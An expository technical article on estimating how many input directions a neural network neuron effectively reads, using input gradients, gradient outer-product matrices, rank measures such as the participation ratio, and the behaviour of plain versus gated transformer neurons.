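# Estimating a Neuron's Effective Input Directions from Input Gradients across Contexts

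## Neurons, read directions and input gradients

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers and outputs a single number, its activation. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, often begin with one neuron. They collect the inputs that activate it most, look for what those inputs have in common, and write down a label such as "dates" or "dog faces". The label is often incomplete because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

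Gradients can be used to count the different things a neuron responds to without labelling them first. The gradient measures how the neuron's activation would change if its input changed slightly, and it is computed on many inputs that activate the neuron. The gradients all point in one direction if the neuron depends on its input in the same way every time, but they may point in several if different inputs activate it by different routes. "Input" can mean either the vector that arrives at the neuron or the state of the network many layers earlier, and the two can give different counts for the same neuron on the same data.

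### What a neuron in a transformer reads

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector called its embedding, and updates that vector layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that later studies of neurons still use. It calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) writes out this sum component by component. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the vector has 768 entries.

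Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a time, and they contain the neurons at issue here. The simplest kind, a plain neuron, computes

a = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the layer's input at that position, w the neuron's weight vector, b a constant and σ an activation function. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then adds a times a second fixed vector to the residual stream. Everything it picks up about x passes through the one number w · x, and two inputs that differ only at right angles to w produce the same activation. At its own input a plain neuron therefore has a single read direction, w.

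The open language models Llama, OLMo and Gemma use gated neurons instead. These compute Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), where Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU and can be replaced by other similar functions. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe a plain neuron as detecting one direction and a gated neuron as detecting two. The gradient of a gated neuron is a weighted sum of w_gate and w_in, with weights that vary from input to input.

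A normalization step rescales the residual stream before it enters an MLP layer. RMSNorm divides every entry by the root mean square of all entries, and LayerNorm subtracts their mean first. A neuron's "own input" is the vector after this step. The gradient with respect to the vector before normalization is different, because changing one entry also changes the divisor.

### Why one label is not enough

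*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each drive it to a large activation and interventions on those activations affect the model's behaviour for both. Input gradients are relevant only to the first condition, because the second concerns what the rest of the network does with the neuron.

Polysemantic neurons are common. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites 2020 work by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. The post also reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 GPT-2 neurons, only 5,203 explanations (under 2%) captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's activation, although some of the failures may be neurons with no describable pattern.

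Even so, most explanation methods give each neuron one static description, and *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that this hides the neuron's other triggers. Looking only at the strongest activations can make the problem worse, because those examples may suggest a single pattern. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons with the features of transcoders, sparse networks trained to stand in for an MLP layer. On a test of how coherent a unit's triggers are, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came only from the top of each activation range, but the neurons' scores dropped noticeably when the examples came from the whole range.

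For several years this seemed a good reason to give up on neurons and train sparse dictionaries of features to replace them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reopened the question. It showed that a circuit of about a hundred MLP neurons was enough to control the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B on a test of subject-verb agreement. If circuits can consist of neurons, then missing one of a neuron's triggers makes the account of the circuit wrong. For example, switching off "the plural-subject neuron" also switches off whatever else that neuron does.

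### The input gradient

Let s be the vector at the chosen input site and a(s) the neuron's activation as a function of it. The input gradient g(s) is the vector of partial derivatives of a with respect to the entries of s. For a small change δ,

a(s + δ) ≈ a(s) + g(s) · δ.

The right-hand side is the neuron's local linearization at s. Stacking the gradients of several neurons on one input as rows gives the Jacobian.

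The idea is older than language models. *Derivatives and inverse of a linear-nonlinear multi-layer spatial vision model* (2016) calls the rows of the Jacobian "local receptive fields". A receptive field is the template that a sensor compares with an image. It would be the same for every image if the visual system were linear, but in a nonlinear system it holds only near the image at which it was computed. In *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses*, Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues (2020) applied the same method to networks trained to predict recordings from human auditory cortex, turning each network into a collection of linear filters, one per moment of sound. *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits*, another study of auditory cortex, likens the computation to fitting a simple model using only small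 perturbations of the stimulus. The gradient is not guaranteed to predict the response to large perturbations.

In a ReLU network, the linear approximation is exact over whole regions of the input space. On any input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) calls the list of which units are on and off the activation pattern, and the set of inputs that share a pattern an activation region. The network's slope is constant within each region. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the regions as convex polytopes, flat-sided cells that together fill the input space. Keshishian and colleagues find the slope by deleting the inactive units, letting the active ones pass their input through unchanged, and multiplying the remaining weights.

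With a single layer of ReLU units between the input site and the neuron, the recipe reduces to one line. If upstream unit i has weight vector uᵢ and the neuron gives that unit the weight wᵢ, then on any input where the neuron itself is on,

g = sum of wᵢuᵢ over the upstream units that are on.

Each pattern of active units gives one gradient. With m upstream units there are at most 2ᵐ patterns, and real data will produce a fraction of them. The gradient changes abruptly when an input crosses from one pattern's region into another's. Smooth activation functions such as Swish have no sharp boundaries, so the gradient changes gradually.

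In 2022, Black and colleagues proposed looking for meaning in the regions themselves, through a "polytope lens". *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) summarizes this as the idea that a direction may be polysemantic across the whole space and still have a single meaning within one region. Clustering gradients is a rougher version of the same idea, since it groups regions where the neuron's slope is similar.

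The term "local linearization" can also refer to a Jacobian computed with some of the model's components frozen. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) computed this Jacobian for several language models, treating the normalization scales, activation gates and attention patterns as constants. Multiplying it by the input embeddings reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million, which the ordinary Jacobian does not do. The match holds only at the input where the Jacobian was computed and fails at nearby inputs. The frozen Jacobian gives a linear map that accounts for the output at that input, while the ordinary gradient gives the effect of a small change to the input. Either can be used to count read directions, but the counts may differ.

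### One direction, two meanings

Suppose a layer input has two coordinates, with the vector e₁ = (1, 0) standing for dogs and e₂ = (0, 1) for violins, an illustration borrowed from *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026). A plain ReLU neuron with weights (1, 1)/√2 and no bias has an activation of about 0.71 on both vectors, so it fires for two unrelated concepts. Yet its gradient with respect to its input is about (0.71, 0.71) for both vectors and for any other input that activates the neuron, so counting gradient directions gives only one.

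The neuron can have one read direction and two meanings because dogs and violins both raise the single number on which it depends. This can happen even when the layer has enough dimensions for every feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same geometry to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. It starts with two features, each on its own neuron axis, and rotates both by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features are still at right angles and no information is lost.

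*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found neurons in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to respond to different things in different corpora. These "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final sentence vector, so each was a fixed direction. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs in one corpus, sentences that open with a date in another, and descriptions of people taking things out of pockets and briefcases in a collection of novels. Across four corpora, the annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random directions behaved in much the same way, which suggests that the variety came from how the corpora lie in BERT's vector space more than from anything special about those coordinates. Gradients with respect to the sentence vector could not have revealed this variety, because each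 neuron's direction there is the same in every context.

Now suppose the input site is one step earlier, at a vector z that feeds two ReLU detectors. One, with weight vector u₁, switches on for dogs, and the other, with weight vector u₂, switches on for violins. Their outputs are the two coordinates the neuron reads. The formula for g gives the following.

| Detectors that are on | Gradient at the neuron's own input | Gradient at z, before the detectors |
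|---|---|---|
| dog only | (1, 1)/√2 | u₁/√2 |
| violin only | (1, 1)/√2 | u₂/√2 |
| both | (1, 1)/√2 | (u₁ + u₂)/√2 |

As long as u₁ and u₂ point in different directions, the gradients at z span two dimensions. The neuron and the inputs are the same at both sites, so the difference comes from the nonlinearity between them. If the detectors were linear, the gradient at z would be (u₁ + u₂)/√2 on every input, and the gradients would span only one dimension. The last row shows how clustering can miscount the detectors. If dogs and violins often appear together, a clustering program may find three groups even though there are only two detectors.

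The number of distinct gradients at an earlier site therefore reflects the number of routes by which inputs reach a neuron. It reflects the number of meanings only to the extent that each meaning has its own route. Bağcı and colleagues explicitly assume that if two distinct concepts activate the same unit, the network must have used different upstream circuits. Their method clusters contribution vectors rather than gradients, multiplying each weight by the upstream activation it acts on. In the example, the contribution vectors are (0.71, 0) for the dog and (0, 0.71) for the violin, so they form two groups at the same site where the gradients form one.

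That success depends on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that the neuron's weight vector lies along the first one, both contribution vectors become (0.71, 0). The outputs of an earlier layer of neurons have natural axes, because the activation function acts on each output separately. The residual stream has no natural axes, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating it along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

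### The procedure in steps

Studies differ in their details, but a count of effective input directions generally goes like this.

1. Choose the neuron and the input site. At the neuron's own input the architecture largely fixes the answer in advance, at one for a plain neuron and at most two for a gated one. An earlier layer or the token embeddings leave something to measure.

2. Collect inputs that activate the neuron. Bağcı and colleagues take the k strongest activations and note that a larger k may bring in more concepts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) considers highly activating inputs alone an unreliable basis for explaining a neuron, and neuron 221 is a warning against relying on a single corpus.

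3. Compute the gradient on each input. In a transformer this means deciding which components to freeze. Arora and colleagues, for instance, freeze the normalization scale, the attention pattern and part of the activation function.

4. Scale every gradient to length one, so that the comparison concerns direction and ignores strength.

5. Cluster the gradients or measure how many dimensions they span. k-means needs the number of clusters in advance, whereas the density-based method in *DUNE*, HDBSCAN, infers it from the data. For dimensions, one averages the product of each gradient with its own transpose to get the gradient outer-product matrix, and takes its rank. Noise tends to push the rank up, so a softer measure is useful, such as the participation ratio: the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares.

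6. Test the result. Push the network's state along each estimated direction and check that the activation moves as predicted, then repeat the count on fresh inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that recovering a direction does not by itself establish how the network uses it.

The choice in step 5 matters most when one trigger is rare. Suppose u₁ and u₂ in the example are orthogonal and no input contains both a dog and a violin. If half the activating inputs contain a dog and half contain a violin, the participation ratio is exactly 2. If nine in ten contain a dog and the rest contain a violin, the same neuron has a participation ratio of about 1.2, although the rank is still 2.

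## What a set of gradients can and cannot determine

When violins are rare, the neuron that takes input from a dog detector and a violin detector has gradients with rank 2 and a participation ratio of about 1.2. Both figures are correct, but neither measures the number of detectors. A collection of gradients determines a subspace, the set of directions along which a small change to the input can alter the activation. It sometimes cannot determine how many detectors produce that subspace or the direction of each one.

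### The multi-index model

Let x be the vector at the chosen input site, with d entries, and let f(x) be the neuron's activation. Suppose that f depends on x only through r weighted sums of its entries. With the weights as the rows of an r × d matrix A,

f(x) = h(Ax),

where h can be any function of r numbers. Statisticians call this a multi-index model. A plain neuron at its own input is the case r = 1, with w as the only row. By the chain rule,

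∇f(x) = Aᵀ∇h(Ax).

This is a weighted sum of the rows of A, with weights that depend on the input, so every gradient lies in the row space of A (the set of all such sums). Conversely, if all the gradients of a function lie in one r-dimensional subspace, then the function has the form h(Ax), and moving x at right angles to the subspace never changes its value (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025, *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*).

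The gradient outer-product matrix collects this information in one place:

M = average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ = Aᵀ (average of ∇h(Ax)∇h(Ax)ᵀ) A.

For a vector z of length one, zᵀMz is the mean squared slope of f along z. The leading eigenvector of M is therefore the direction in which a small change to the input has the largest mean squared effect. Averaging the gradients instead would lose much of this information, because slopes of opposite sign cancel. For example, the slope of x₁² is negative below zero and positive above it, so the average gradient is zero if the inputs lie evenly around zero. The outer products are never negative along x₁, so they cannot cancel.

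If the rows of A are independent, M recovers the whole row space exactly when the r × r matrix in the middle is invertible. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) call this condition nondegeneracy in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*. The condition fails when h is flat along the same combination of its r arguments at every input in the sample. For example, if no activating input contains a violin, no gradient contains the violin detector's direction u₂, and M has rank 1 however many dog pictures are averaged. The sample size also limits the rank of M, since n gradients span at most n dimensions.

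Xia and colleagues introduced the outer product of gradients in 2002 for regression problems with many predictors, to find the few combinations of predictors on which an outcome depends. Constantine's 2015 book *Active Subspaces* applies the same matrix to models with many parameters and calls the span of its leading eigenvectors the active subspace. In regression, the gradients have to be estimated because the function is unknown, a difficulty that doesn't arise for a neuron in an artificial network.

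A function can be steep enough to give M a large eigenvalue without varying by much. Tansley and colleagues construct the example f(x) = (1/n) cos(n²x₁) + x₂. With n = 10, the first term never moves f more than 0.1 away from x₂, but its slope reaches 10. If x₁ is spread evenly between −π and π, the eigenvalue of M for x₁ is 50, compared with 1 for x₂. Anyone who looked only at the leading direction would conclude that f depends almost entirely on x₁. Moving the input a longer distance along x₁ would show that f changes little.

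### Three measures of rank

Because noise inflates the exact rank of M, three other measures are in common use. Their definitions use pᵢ, the share of eigenvalue i in the sum of all eigenvalues:

- The numerical rank is the number of eigenvalues above a chosen cutoff, such as 5% of the largest.
- The participation ratio is 1 / Σpᵢ², which is the definition given earlier rewritten in terms of shares.
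- The entropy rank is exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy of the shares.

All three measures equal k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, but they differ when the nonzero eigenvalues have uneven shares of the total. For example, suppose two orthogonal directions have shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The squares sum to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so the participation ratio is 1/0.82 ≈ 1.22. The entropy is 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, so the entropy rank is exp(0.325) ≈ 1.38. Small shares add less to the participation ratio than to the entropy rank, and the entropy rank is never below the participation ratio.

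| Eigenvalue shares | Exact rank | Numerical rank, 5% cutoff | Participation ratio | Entropy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 and a hundred of 0.001 | 101 | 1 | 1.23 | 2.19 |

The last row shows a neuron with one real direction and a tenth of its gradient energy scattered as noise. Its participation ratio is almost the same as that of a neuron with a real second direction at 0.1, so the participation ratio alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The entropy rank does distinguish them, but it misleadingly gives the noisy neuron the higher count. The list of eigenvalues shows the difference clearly and is worth reporting alongside any single number.

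The participation ratio can be well below the number of detectors because some detectors appear rarely or because the angles between their directions are small. For two equally common directions of equal strength at an angle θ, the ratio is 2/(1 + cos²θ), which is 1.6 at 60 degrees and 1.14 at 30. Strength also affects the ratio if the gradients keep their original lengths. Suppose the violin detector appears in one activating input out of ten but the neuron gives it three times the weight of the dog detector. Squaring turns the factor of three into nine, which offsets the violin detector's rarity, so the two shares are equal and the participation ratio is 2. Scaling each gradient to length one removes the effect of strength, so the ratio then depends only on rarity and angle.

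### Rank and the number of clusters

Clustering the gradients finds groups with similar values, and the number of groups can differ from the rank, which is the number of independent directions the gradients span. The four small functions below show how large the difference can be. Here [z]₊ is ReLU applied to z.

| Function | Rank | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| [x₁ − 2]₊ + [x₂ − 2]₊, two detectors rarely on together | 2 | 2 |
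| Three detectors in one plane, never on together | 2 | 3 |
| x₁² + x₂² | 2 | none |
| [x₁ + x₂ − 1.5]₊, with x₁ and x₂ each 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the two-detector function, let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables, with each detector on for about 2% of inputs. Both are on for only about 1% of the inputs that activate either. Nearly all the nonzero gradients are therefore (1, 0) or (0, 1), and rank and clustering both give two, but this agreement depends on the thresholds. Tansley and colleagues analyse the same sum with both thresholds at zero and inputs equally likely to fall in each quadrant. The activating inputs then divide evenly among the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Clustering would find three groups for two detectors, as it would when dogs and violins often appear together, but the rank is still 2. The eigenvalue shares are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a participation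 ratio of 1.6.

Suppose three detectors in a plane have directions 120 degrees apart, inputs are drawn uniformly from the unit circle, and each detector switches on when the input's component along its direction exceeds 0.6. No two detectors are ever on at once, so the nonzero gradients take exactly three values. But a plane has only two independent directions, so the gradients have rank 2, and their participation ratio is also exactly 2. Under superposition, when detectors outnumber the dimensions they share, rank always undercounts them.

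The gradient of x₁² + x₂² is (2x₁, 2x₂), which points directly away from the origin. If the inputs are spread evenly around the origin, the gradients point in every direction of the plane equally often. They span two dimensions but don't form distinct groups, although k-means with k = 5 would still divide them into five clusters.

Gradients can also turn gradually without covering all angles. *Local EGOP for Continuous Index Learning* (2026) presents a method for this case, Local EGOP, and tests it on points scattered around a helix. Such data are "continuous single-index", meaning that a single direction matters near any one point and that this direction changes along the curve. Over the whole data set, the same function needs two directions if the number of input dimensions is even and three if it is odd. In a five-dimensional version, a wide ReLU network predicted about as well as a model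 designed to use a three-dimensional subspace, and Local EGOP beat both once the sample was moderately large. A global rank of 3 is correct for that function but does not reveal its simpler local structure.

The function [x₁ + x₂ − 1.5]₊ is a conjunction because it is positive only when both features are present, and its gradient is then (1, 1). Without the 1.5, the neuron would activate for either feature alone, as the dog-and-violin neuron does at its own input, and the gradient would still be (1, 1) on every activating input. "And" and "or" therefore produce identical gradients here. They differ in which inputs activate the neuron, so someone who counts gradient directions also has to look at the inputs that produced them.

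### From a subspace to individual directions

Even when M recovers the row space of A perfectly, it does not determine the rows of A. Let Q be any invertible r × r matrix. Replacing A with QA and h(z) with h(Q⁻¹z) leaves f the same on every input. The rows of QA can be any r linearly independent vectors in the row space, so f does not determine which of these sets to choose unless h is restricted.

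The eigenvectors of M may not match the directions of a network's detectors, because the eigenvectors are always at right angles to one another and the detectors need not be. If two equally common detectors have directions 60 degrees apart, one eigenvector runs midway between them and the other is perpendicular to it, so neither eigenvector points along a detector's direction. When two eigenvalues are equal, as for the three detectors in a plane, the choice of eigenvectors is also arbitrary.

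One might hope that a complete record, with the gradient at every possible input, would do better than M. Such a record determines f up to a constant. It does not always determine how the network computes f. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, study two-layer networks that compute a linear function exactly. Their construction rests on the identity [z]₊ − [−z]₊ = z, and a small instance is

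[x₁ + x₂]₊ − [−x₁ − x₂]₊ + [x₁ − x₂]₊ − [−x₁ + x₂]₊ = 2x₁.

Four ReLU units, each with input weights at 45 degrees to the first axis, can add up to a function whose gradient is (2, 0) everywhere. Counting directions from the gradients at x always gives one, but no hidden unit's weights point along it. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that for any width of four or more and any chosen angle up to 90 degrees, there are infinitely many exact solutions whose units are at that angle to the true direction. All these solutions have the same gradient outer-product matrix.

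Training may not produce such arrangements. The same paper proves that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, turns every hidden unit close to the true direction or its opposite if the weights start small enough. In one run with 1,000 hidden units, the largest remaining angle first fell below 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) at step 3,540, well before the error became small at around step 6,440. The proof covers linear targets, Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks without biases, a much simpler setting than a language model. The result also concerns what training does, and input gradients cannot show whether the units have aligned, because they would be the same either way.

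Individual directions can be recovered once something is known about the form of h. In a ReLU network, the gradient is piecewise constant. At the boundary where an upstream unit switches on, it jumps by that unit's weight vector uᵢ times the weight the neuron gives the unit, so subtracting the gradients on the two sides gives the unit's direction. For [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊, the rank shows only that the function uses the whole plane. Tansley and colleagues point out that the gradient jumps on the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, so a network with two hidden units and no biases can compute this function only with one unit along each axis.

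The four-unit network above is an exception because its jumps cancel. When x crosses the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, one unit stops contributing (1, 1) to the gradient and its partner starts contributing the same vector. Jumps therefore reveal only the units whose effects do not cancel in f. Using them also requires pairs of inputs on either side of a single boundary, whereas a clustering program pools gradients from unrelated inputs and ignores which input each came from.

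Smooth activation functions have second derivatives in place of jumps. Suppose f(x) = φ(u₁ · x) + … + φ(uᵣ · x) for a smooth φ and independent directions uᵢ. The matrix of second derivatives is

H(x) = sum of φ″(uᵢ · x) uᵢuᵢᵀ.

The vectors uᵢ are the same at every input and only their coefficients vary. Within the row space, the product of H at one input and the inverse of H at another has the uᵢ as its eigenvectors, provided that the ratios of the coefficients at the two inputs all differ. The method fails for x₁² + x₂² because its second derivatives are constant, which makes every ratio 1. This function has no unique pair of directions to recover, since the sum of squares along any two perpendicular axes of the plane is the same function.

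Sparsity is an assumption about the data rather than the activation function. If only one or two detectors are on for each input, most gradients lie on or near a few lines through the origin, and one can search for a set of directions that expresses each gradient with very few nonzero coefficients. Clustering is the special case with one detector per input. A sparse search can find three directions in a plane, which rank alone cannot reveal. If dogs and violins always appeared together, however, their directions would occur only as the sum u₁ + u₂, and no search could separate them. Experiments on networks with planted directions can test how often such assumptions hold well enough to be useful.

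### The neural feature ansatz

Gradients show which directions matter to the output, and weights show which directions a layer is able to read. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that training brings the two into line. Their neural feature ansatz states that, for a trained layer with weight matrix W,

WᵀW is proportional to M^α

for some positive power α, where M is now the gradient outer-product matrix of the network's output with respect to the layer's input. They found it to hold approximately in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. For a single plain neuron at its own input it is true trivially, because WᵀW and M are both multiples of wwᵀ. For a whole layer it is a substantive claim, and if it were reliable, one could estimate either matrix from the other.

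Tansley and colleagues proved the ansatz for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. In a network with L layers the power is 1/L. The proof assumes training by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and "balanced" starting weights, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ for the first two layers and likewise for each later pair. Gradient flow preserves this balance. With two layers and Jacobian W₂W₁, the argument takes one line:

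M = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

Taking the square root gives the ansatz with α = 1/2, and repeating the substitution extends the result to more layers. If the starting weights are unbalanced, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removes the imbalance exponentially. In a five-layer network that started unbalanced, the cosine similarity between the two sides of the relation rose from 0.915 to 1.000 during training.

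With ReLU, the ansatz can fail even for a network that fits its target perfectly. The counterexample is again [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊ with thresholds at zero. The weight matrix is the identity, so WᵀW has two equal eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues of M are 0.75 and 0.25, and no positive power makes them equal. Adding a third hidden unit with weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero makes the ansatz hold exactly with α = 1, although the unit has no effect on the network's output. In this example, the failure has little effect on counting directions because both matrices have rank 2. Only the soft measures differ, with a participation ratio of 2 for the weights and 1.6 for the gradients.

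In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) found a more serious failure. They trained a two-layer network with squared activations on the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. All but about one in 100,000 training inputs were the vector (1, 1, 0, 0). At that vector the output has a slight slope along x₁ and x₂ and none along x₃ and x₄, so the first two coordinates dominate M. The weights instead emphasize x₃ and x₄, because the coefficient of x₃x₄ is 50 times larger and fitting it takes larger weights, however rarely that term affects the output. The cosine similarity between M and WᵀW was below 0.068. The paper proves that, for any power α, suitable data can bring the correlation arbitrarily close to zero.

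In place of the ansatz, Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive a relation that must hold wherever training with weight decay has settled:

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) × sum over examples of (∇ℓᵢ)xᵢᵀ,

where xᵢ is the layer's input on example i, ∇ℓᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to that input, n the number of examples and λ the strength of the weight decay. On the adversarial data set its cosine similarity with the weights was 0.994. It also generally matched the weights better than the ansatz did in five-layer networks trained on two standard image collections. The formula uses the loss and the inputs as well as the gradients, so it is no help to someone who has only a neuron's input gradients.

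Even if the ansatz held exactly, it would not determine the individual neurons' directions. WᵀW is the sum of wᵢwᵢᵀ over the layer's neurons, and multiplying W on the left by any rotation changes the neurons' weight vectors without changing that sum. The counterexamples also show that a direction can account for most of a layer's weights and almost none of its gradient energy, or the reverse, so a count of directions from weights may differ from a count from gradients on data even when both are correct.

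### Gradients of a fitted function

Backpropagation gives the exact gradients of a neuron in an artificial network. For a neuron in a brain, researchers have only recordings, so they fit a model to them and differentiate the model. The fitted model's gradients can point away from the true subspace, and two results from 2026 help identify when this happens. Both concern kernel ridge regression, which predicts the response to a new input from its similarity to the training inputs.

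Zhu and colleagues prove that a fitted model's gradients can recover the subspace a target depends on, even though the model's predictions may still be poor. Their inputs have d entries, each 1 or −1, and the target is a polynomial of r weighted sums. With somewhat more than dᵖ examples but fewer than dᵖ⁺¹, the fit captures roughly the part of the target with degree p or lower. If that part varies along all r directions, and the subspace is not too concentrated on any single input coordinate, the r leading eigenvectors of the fit's gradient outer-product matrix converge to the true subspace as d grows. One of their test targets adds a fourth-degree polynomial to a linear term in the same direction. Accurate prediction needs on the order of d⁴ examples, but slightly more than d are enough to find the direction from the linear term. In simulations with d = 100, the estimated direction became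 accurate while the prediction error was still fairly large.

That theorem needs the condition on the low-degree part. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without it, using Gaussian inputs and purely quadratic targets such as x₁² + x₂² with its mean subtracted. The true function's gradients span the right plane, but a quadratic fit in d input dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 coefficients to estimate. If the number of examples n grows more slowly than d² (by some fixed power of d), estimation noise dominates the coefficients. The fraction of the fit's total gradient energy that lies in the true subspace is then at most of order (n + d)/d², which shrinks to zero. With 1,000 input dimensions and 10,000 examples, there are 500,500 coefficients, and the true plane would hold a few percent of the energy, up to a constant factor.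 Collecting more gradients from the same fit does not help, because the result already assumes a perfect average over fresh inputs.

This is consistent with the guarantee from Zhu and colleagues, which begins only above d² examples because a purely quadratic target has no linear part to reveal its directions early. The information is still in the data. Dandi and colleagues recover the same subspace with only somewhat more than d log d examples, by averaging the response times xxᵀ and keeping the r eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. The fitted quadratic contains nearly the same matrix, and its true directions can stand out individually even when thousands of small errors outweigh them in total. A participation ratio computed from such a fit would mostly measure those errors, so it would be better to examine the leading eigenvectors.

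## How the activation function and gating shape the gradient

The gradients of a neuron with respect to its own input, the normalized vector x that enters its layer, lie in a subspace that can be read from the weights without estimation. This subspace is a line for an ungated neuron and at most a plane for a gated one. The activation function and the data determine where on that line or plane each gradient falls, and therefore how many groups a clustering program will find.

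### Plain neurons

Let z = w · x + b, so that a = σ(z). By the chain rule,

∇a = σ′(z)w.

Every gradient is the fixed vector w multiplied by σ′(z), so the rank is at most 1 for any activation function and any number of contexts. For ReLU, σ′(z) is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Most language models use smoother functions. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) defines the two common ones as Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), also known as SiLU, and GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Both dip slightly below zero for negative z, so their slopes change sign.

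| z | ReLU slope | GELU slope | Swish slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0 | practically 0 | −0.002 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The GELU slope is negative below about z = −0.75 and the Swish slope below about −1.28, so the gradient there points along −w. This doesn't affect the gradient outer-product matrix, because the signs cancel when a vector is multiplied by its own transpose. But clustering by cosine similarity will produce two groups, one along w and one along −w. Keeping only inputs with a positive activation prevents this, since both slopes are at least 0.5 when z is positive. Clustering on the absolute value of the cosine also prevents it.

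Scaling the gradients to length one makes the problem worse. A slope of −0.002 becomes −1, so an input on which the neuron is practically off counts as much as one that activates it strongly. An inactive ReLU neuron has a gradient of exactly zero, which has no direction. If the software adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, all these inputs end up at the origin and may form their own group. Older activation functions such as tanh also flatten at the top. At z = 4, a tanh neuron is almost at its maximum, but its slope is about 0.001. A filter on activation would keep that input, so these neurons also need a filter on gradient length.

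### Gated neurons

For a gated neuron, let g = w_gate · x and u = w_in · x, so that a = σ(g)u. The product rule gives

∇a = σ′(g)u w_gate + σ(g)w_in.

Only the coefficients of the two vectors depend on the context, so the gradients span at most two dimensions, however many contexts are sampled. If σ(g) is frozen, as in the Jacobians that Golden computed, the first term disappears, leaving only σ(g)w_in. The rank then drops to 1 for the same neuron on the same data.

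The rank is also 1 if w_gate and w_in are parallel. Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosine between them in 12 language models and found that it was mostly close to zero, with outliers in almost every layer. The architecture does not guarantee that the two weights stay nearly orthogonal. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked the absolute cosine during the training of two models and saw it rise steadily, which they attribute to long training with weight decay. Partial alignment leaves the rank at 2 but lowers a soft count such as the participation ratio. Suppose the weights have equal length and cosine c, g and u are equal in size, and u is positive on half the inputs and negative on the rest. The participation ratio of the unnormalized gradients is then about 2/(1 + c²), which is 2 for orthogonal weights and 1.32 for a cosine of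 0.72.

If w_gate and w_in are orthogonal unit vectors and g is large enough that σ(g) ≈ g and σ′(g) ≈ 1, the gradient is approximately u w_gate + g w_in, so its position in the plane depends on u and g. A strongly open gate (large g) makes the neuron sensitive to changes along w_in, and a large u makes it sensitive to changes along w_gate.

| (g, u) | Activation | Gradient, as (w_gate part, w_in part) | Angle from w_in |
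|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 16 | (4, 4) | 45° |
| (4, 1) | 4 | (1, 4) | 14° |
| (4, −1) | −4 | (−1, 4) | −14° |
| (4, −4) | −16 | (−4, 4) | −45° |

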